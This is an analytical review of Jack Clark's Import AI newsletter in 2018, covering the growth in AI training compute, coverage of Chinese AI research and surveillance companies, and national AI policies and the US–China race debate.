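The obvious problem was money. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when it would run out. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of it fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put AlphaGo Zero at roughly $10 million, and then set ceilings:

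| Who pays | Most they could spend on one experiment | Time until the trend reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large technology company | $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google | 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| The US government | $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as on the Manhattan Project | 5 to 6 years |

Special hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. So the trend could last 10 years at most, unless AI made the economy grow at an unprecedented rate. Brockman had just told a House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years. Carey called this bold, because private companies would have dropped out by then.

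Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* argued that the trend can easily be read as a sign that extremely capable systems will arrive later, not sooner as many had concluded. If the progress of those six years needed 300,000 times more compute, and nobody can afford to repeat that increase, progress might well slow down. Which reading is right depends on how much of the progress came from compute, which OpenAI's graph doesn't show.

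The trend slowed sooner than Carey's ceilings required. A later re-analysis of 31 systems from the same period found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's estimate for that period was about right. The same method gave 5.7 months when extended to 93 systems and to early 2022. One likely reason for the slower rate is that DeepMind's Go programs, at the end of OpenAI's graph, were far larger than anything else of their time and made the line steeper. The newest figure is from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that training compute for the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020.

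| Systems | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's selection, from 2012 | 3.4 months | about 11.5-fold |
| 93 systems, 2012 to early 2022 | 5.7 months | about 4.3-fold |
| Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | about 5-fold |

Small differences in doubling time produce enormous differences in compute over several years. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly 3,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 100 million-fold over those eight years. Companies now reveal less about their training, so larger runs may exist, but they are very unlikely to be large enough to close that gap.

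Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, though he seems to have set the limit on private spending too low. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That covers everything the company runs, including serving customers, so no single experiment has necessarily cost $20 billion. But at that rate Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018, spends about twice that much in a year.

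Training runs have also nearly reached one of Carey's milestones. He estimated that simulating a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, and that training runs would reach that amount within 3.5 years if the 2018 trend continued. Grok 4, trained some seven years after he wrote, used about 5.8 million. Other brain models give figures from 200 petaflop/s-days to 70 trillion, so the near-match is a poor test of intelligence. It does show that slower growth delayed the largest runs by only a few years.

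### Clark's part, and compute in the newsletter

The Charter has no named authors. As OpenAI's head of communications, Clark probably saw drafts, but his only documented link to it is that he presented it to Congress. AI Impacts credits "AI and Compute" to Hernandez and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the Malicious Use report with Clark. OpenAI thanks Clark and four others "for assistance" with "AI and Compute", but doesn't specify what he did.

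Clark did not promote the analysis in the newsletter straight away. Issue 95 came out five days after the analysis, but neither that issue nor the next four has an item on it, although issue 97 mentioned OpenAI's fellowship programme. Readers would have recognised the subject anyway. Issue 83 had included LeCun's remark about his students' shortage of graphics chips. In issue 93, Clark reported that Facebook had set an image recognition record by first training on a billion photos, with a system that could use up to 336 graphics chips. In a comparison in the same issue, Google's own AI chip was about as fast as Nvidia's best and cheaper for the work done. Clark doubted that other companies could easily match the billions Nvidia was spending on research.

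In issue 96, less than two weeks after "AI and Compute", Clark named this theme "Big Empiricism", and warned readers that the term was a buzzword. He applied it to a Google study that tested a common assumption, that a system which does well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, will also be a good starting point for other image tasks. The researchers tried 13 such systems on 12 tasks in three different ways. ImageNet scores were a weak guide to performance when the researchers used the systems unchanged, and a better one when they trained them further on the new task. The idea was neither new nor difficult, but running every combination took a great deal of compute. Clark saw AI science splitting into two tracks, with many organisations doing basic research and a few, usually rich ones, studying questions that require very large computers.

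The split he described was real, but it was easy to overstate in 2018. OpenAI itself wrote that important results did not require massive compute, and listed recent ones that used modest amounts. Several items in issue 96 would fit on such a list, including a system that estimated people's heart rates from video.

The remedy Clark proposed to Congress, more doctoral places, also addressed only half of the problem. It would produce more researchers, and in issue 95 he complained again that AI courses were filling up while companies hired the professors away. But the new students would still have had only LeCun's handful of chips. OpenAI came closer to addressing this in a later addendum to "AI and Compute", where it asked policymakers to consider more money for academic research because some kinds were becoming so expensive. In a footnote, it mentioned its proposal to NIST for dedicated compute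 clusters where universities and companies could test the safety of AI systems together.

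## Chinese research and government policy in the newsletter

Clark told Congress that stronger universities would keep the United States at the front of AI research. The obvious challenger was China, whose government had announced in July 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Import AI covered China through research papers, news about companies selling surveillance systems, and accounts of state strategy. Clark judged these papers much as he judged everyone else's. He reported the most striking surveillance news without comment, which is odd because he scolded researchers for ignoring misuse.

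### Papers from Chinese laboratories

Issue 92, from 30 April, opens with MobileFaceNet, a face recognition network that Chinese researchers had shrunk to about a million parameters. It ran in 24 milliseconds on a phone processor. Clark reported accuracies of 99.28% and 93.05% on two standard face datasets, compared with 98.70% and 89.27% for ShuffleNet, a slightly slower network with more parameters. MobileFaceNet therefore made about 45% fewer errors on the first dataset and 35% fewer on the second.

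One of the researchers' changes was near the end of the network, where similar networks usually average what they have detected across the whole picture, giving a corner as much weight as the middle. MobileFaceNet instead learns how much weight to give each position, which suits faces because the eyes and nose tend to be in the same place. Clark's only comment was that smaller models would make such systems easier to deploy widely. Five weeks later he called another team's silence about misuse "astonishing".

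Clark wrote at more length in issue 95 about an agent that played King of Glory, a Tencent game in which players fight over a map with heroes, much as in Dota. Researchers at Tencent and the University of Pittsburgh used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. They fed the results of earlier searches into later ones, an idea from AlphaGo Zero. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent and four variants of itself, one of which had learned from 100,000 examples of human play. Clark pointed out that people had hand-picked the 41 numbers used to describe each situation to the agent, and that the researchers hadn't acknowledged how much this helped.

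Clark concluded that Chinese laboratories were working on problems about as large as those at some Western laboratories, with "more commonality here than I think people presume", and he hoped the researchers would meet to discuss harder games. The paper is good evidence of shared interests but weaker evidence about scale, because Clark gave no figure for the computing power and the agent's opponents were all programs. One of the two institutions was in Pennsylvania, so the paper is a better example of collaboration than of a Chinese laboratory reaching the same point alone.

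In issue 89, Clark covered a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that controlled more than thirty StarCraft units at once, though only ranged ground units of a single type. He thought it was hard to compare with other work because the field had no shared tests and DeepMind was using the game's sequel. Two weeks into 2019, *Import AI 129* covered a Tencent network that had first trained on the company's new collection of 18 million labelled images. It scored higher on ImageNet than a Google system that had started with about 300 million, and Clark wrote that he couldn't see why.

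### Cameras and the companies behind them

SenseTime, a Chinese company that supplied face recognition to businesses and public bodies, raised $600 million in April. In issue 89, Clark relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would use the money to build at least five supercomputers in major cities within a year. The supercomputers would run a service code-named Viper, which would automatically tag live video from office face scanners, cash machines and traffic cameras. Viper was meant to handle thousands of feeds, and eventually 100,000 at once.

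Clark labelled this "Strategic compute", applying to surveillance the argument he had made about DeepMind's 500 processors. These were the plans of a company that had just been seeking investment, so the figure of 100,000 feeds is better evidence of its ambitions than of its abilities. According to the next note, Intellifusion, another Chinese startup, was already helping the local government in Shenzhen identify jaywalkers on street cameras and text them pictures of their own faces, along with personal information.

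Neither item has a "Why it matters" paragraph. Perhaps Clark thought the facts were alarming enough, but his readers missed an obvious connection to MobileFaceNet, which appeared three weeks later and was the kind of research that makes systems like Shenzhen's cheaper.

He came closer in August, when he introduced a paper by Tencent and Peking University as "sim2real, but for surveillance". The researchers trained software to follow a person entirely in simulation. They rewarded it for keeping the target in the middle of the picture at a steady distance, and varied the surfaces, speeds and routes so that it wouldn't depend on any one setting. They then put the software on a small wheeled robot. Clark reported that the robot kept up with a walking person most of the time, both in a room with a glass wall and on a cluttered rooftop. The person was following a set path, so a crowded station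 would be a much harder test.

By January 2019 Clark was making the connection himself. He described a system from the face recognition company Megvii that estimates how people are standing or moving, and noted that the same software could improve a fitness game, flag a crowd of protesters who were becoming violent, or pick out one person behaving unusually in a station. This was his omni-use argument, and it fits surveillance better than drones because adapting the game's software for a police camera needs almost no new technology.

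### What the Chinese state wanted

For background on Beijing's plans, Clark recommended an August 2017 essay, published by the Paulson Institute in Chicago, in which a former US State Department employee argued that Chinese leaders had long seen technology as a source of national power and wanted to develop it at home. Based on this history, Clark expected China to reach the frontier in AI, turn its abilities into products, and use the income to pay for more research. The essay's precedents were high-voltage power lines and nuclear reactors, which China had first built on a huge scale for itself. China might then use the size of its market to set technical standards for everyone else.

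Reactors and power lines are awkward models for AI because governments decide which ones a country has, while anyone can download a neural network. The Chinese papers that Clark covered were also mostly free to read online. City-wide camera systems are much more like reactors and power lines, since the buyer is often a government and the supplier can export the whole package.

In July, Clark mentioned China's military-civil AI development in the title of issue 102. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government moves technology between its armed forces and civilian companies and universities. American officials wanted something similar. The new US National Defense Strategy, which Clark had quoted in issue 78, called for investment in military AI, "including rapid application of commercial breakthroughs". American companies could refuse to take part, however, as Google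 did in June.

### A guest writer on policy

The newsletter reported Google's refusal in its guest section, "AI Policy with Matthew van der Merwe", which first appeared in issue 96, on 28 May. Clark edited the section lightly and told readers to credit van der Merwe for it but to direct any blame to Clark himself.

In issue 97, van der Merwe reported that Google would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. He suggested that direct military uses might be among the industry's easier ethical dilemmas, because AI is so strongly dual-use. Clark added a signed aside, wondering how much influence Google could still have on military standards now that the Pentagon would see it as "deeply partisan". His concern was fair, because a company that withdraws from military work loses the chance to help set those standards.

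A week later Clark covered the seven principles Google published after its staff protested, which included avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. Google also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue. Clark thought the list notable because public companies rarely restrict themselves so abruptly. But a contractor could easily get around the ban on weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, by saying that software for analysing footage has some other purpose. Clark had voluntary limits like these in mind when he preferred norms to law. Google dropped the list in February 2025, less than seven years after publishing it.

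In November, *Import AI 119* carried van der Merwe's report that Microsoft would still bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, despite protests from its employees. Microsoft argued that if it left the market, it would lose its say in how the military used AI. Google had withdrawn its own bid after a backlash from staff, though according to a note in brackets, it may simply have lacked the necessary security certifications.

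Van der Merwe also covered surveillance in the United States. The American Civil Liberties Union had obtained public records showing that law enforcement agencies in three states used Amazon's Rekognition, which could track faces in real time and recognise up to 100 people in one image. The ACLU feared that police would monitor who attended protests. Intellifusion was doing something similar in Shenzhen, but the Rekognition coverage included civil liberties objections and a comment on what happens when governments depend on powerful AI companies.

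His report on India's AI strategy in issue 98 was drier. The government had picked five sectors (healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport) and proposed one set of centres to do research and another to apply it with private partners. The obstacles it listed included a shortage of expertise, high costs and a lack of privacy rules.

Van der Merwe's best item for judging such plans was about Britain's Alvey Programme, a partnership between universities and industry. The government committed about £1 billion to it, in today's money, in 1983. The programme built up a community of AI researchers, but the government ended it after five years because companies often could not or would not invest enough to turn the research into products. He noted that governments were now proposing very similar partnerships. Few of the plans that Clark covered in 2018 dealt with the risk that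 companies would invest too little.

### Plans in Europe and Washington

Clark wrote up most of the other national plans himself, and often compared them with China's. Issue 91 covered a promise by 25 European countries to "join forces" on AI, which Clark described as a good-faith promise to coordinate. He argued that China and the United States each had hundreds of millions of people writing in one language and could pay for large national research programmes. European countries, he wrote, would have to band together or end up without any major AI companies, as had happened in cloud computing.

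The following week Clark summarised, without assessing it, a report of almost 200 pages by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee recommended that the government prepare for disruption to jobs, treat health service records as a national source of value, and hold a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019. It also proposed five principles, one of which was that no AI should ever have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

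Clark was more critical of the US government. The White House announced a committee of senior research officials in May, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's deputy chief technology officer, said the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts". Clark doubted that leaving most AI development to the private sector was the best choice when France and China were committing so much public money. This comparison leaves out American companies' heavy spending on AI. His argument is stronger for things companies have little reason to pay for, such as university teaching.

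In November, after Lars Klingbeil, general secretary of Germany's Social Democrats, demanded billions for AI so that the country wouldn't fall behind, Clark wrote that politicians had come to treat success in AI as a sign of national competitiveness. He thought each such speech would encourage others to talk the same way. Clark had already written about AI in similar terms in his items on Europe and the White House.

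### Did coverage of China grow?

Four issues from January and four from December give little evidence that China took up more of the newsletter as the year went on. The figures below include every item about China or about research from a Chinese institution, but leave out the notices about OpenAI and the short stories.

| Issues | Items | China items | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75–78 (January) | 30 | 3 | 10% |
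| 124–127 (December) | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| December, adding Microsoft's chatbot for China | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| December, also adding a paper from a university in Taiwan | 25 | 5 | 20% |

A repost of Clark (2018) in *Import AI 127* is dated 31 December, so the second sample runs to the end of the year.

The January items were all research: a virtual model of a Beijing district for testing traffic cameras, a paper on finding names in Chinese text, and a comparison of programs that track pedestrians in thermal video. In December, Clark covered a SenseTime paper on software that designs neural networks, without mentioning the company's cameras. He also covered TextBugger, by researchers at Zhejiang University, Alibaba and two American universities. It fooled text-analysis services from Amazon and Microsoft every time, with changes as small as writing "terrib1e" for "terrible". The third item, by van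 der Merwe, was about rivalry between China and the United States.

These samples are far too small to rule out real growth, and one item more or less moves the share by three or four percentage points. China news was also unevenly spread across issues. Issue 89 had three items, or four if the one on jaywalkers is counted separately, while issues 94, 96, 98 and 99 had none. Counting by institution is also imprecise, because joint papers like TextBugger count as Chinese even when half the universities are American. The guest section is a clearer change. Van der Merwe wrote six of the 25 items in December, which gave readers regular policy coverage they had not had in January.

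### The race and its critics

Jeffrey Ding of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to measure China's position more directly in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. MIRI, a Californian AI safety institute, listed it among the news in its *April 2018 Newsletter* (2018). Ding compared hardware, data, research and the commercial sector, and put China's overall capability at about half that of the United States, with China ahead only in access to data. He warned that Westerners tended to overrate Chinese AI.

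In a Brookings poll of about 1,500 American adults that van der Merwe reported in issue 96, only 15% named China as the leading country in AI, behind the United States at 21% and Japan at 19%. Asked which country would lead in ten years, 21% chose the United States and 20% China. Ding's warning applied less to the American public than to people like Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google's business in China, whose book *AI Superpowers* van der Merwe discussed in issue 127.

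Lee argued that the age of discovery in AI was ending and an age of implementation had begun. He thought success would now depend on energetic entrepreneurs, capable engineers and large amounts of data, and that China had plenty of each. Van der Merwe contrasted this with a review in *Foreign Affairs* that cited a steady stream of smaller innovations and experts who thought data overhyped. The same issue contained better evidence that discovery was continuing. Clark reported that BERT, a recent Google language model, improved document search by 50 to 100%.

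The other objection was that talk of a race could help to start one. In May Clark covered a survey of AGI safety research from the Australian National University, which noted that the public story of a US–China arms race contradicted most of the AI community's policy advice. The *Foreign Affairs* review warned that a race might lead each side to militarise the technology and cut back on safety to save time. Lee agreed that both countries should avoid a race, but van der Merwe thought the book's title and tone encouraged one anyway.

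The objection has a limit, because governments can compete whether or not newsletters mention it, and keeping quiet about SenseTime would not have reduced surveillance. It is more persuasive when applied to exaggeration, because a government that believes its rival is nearly level has more reason to hurry than one that believes Ding's estimate. Contact between researchers also helps with this, and there was a little of it in 2018. In October Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, which already included the major American companies and worked on ethical standards.

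By January 2025 the gap in models looked much smaller than Ding's estimate for 2018. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, so the gap was wider than that comparison suggests.

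Lee had expected data to be the bottleneck. In October 2022, the US government tried to slow China down by restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The restrictions targeted computing power, which Clark had been calling strategic since the start of 2018.
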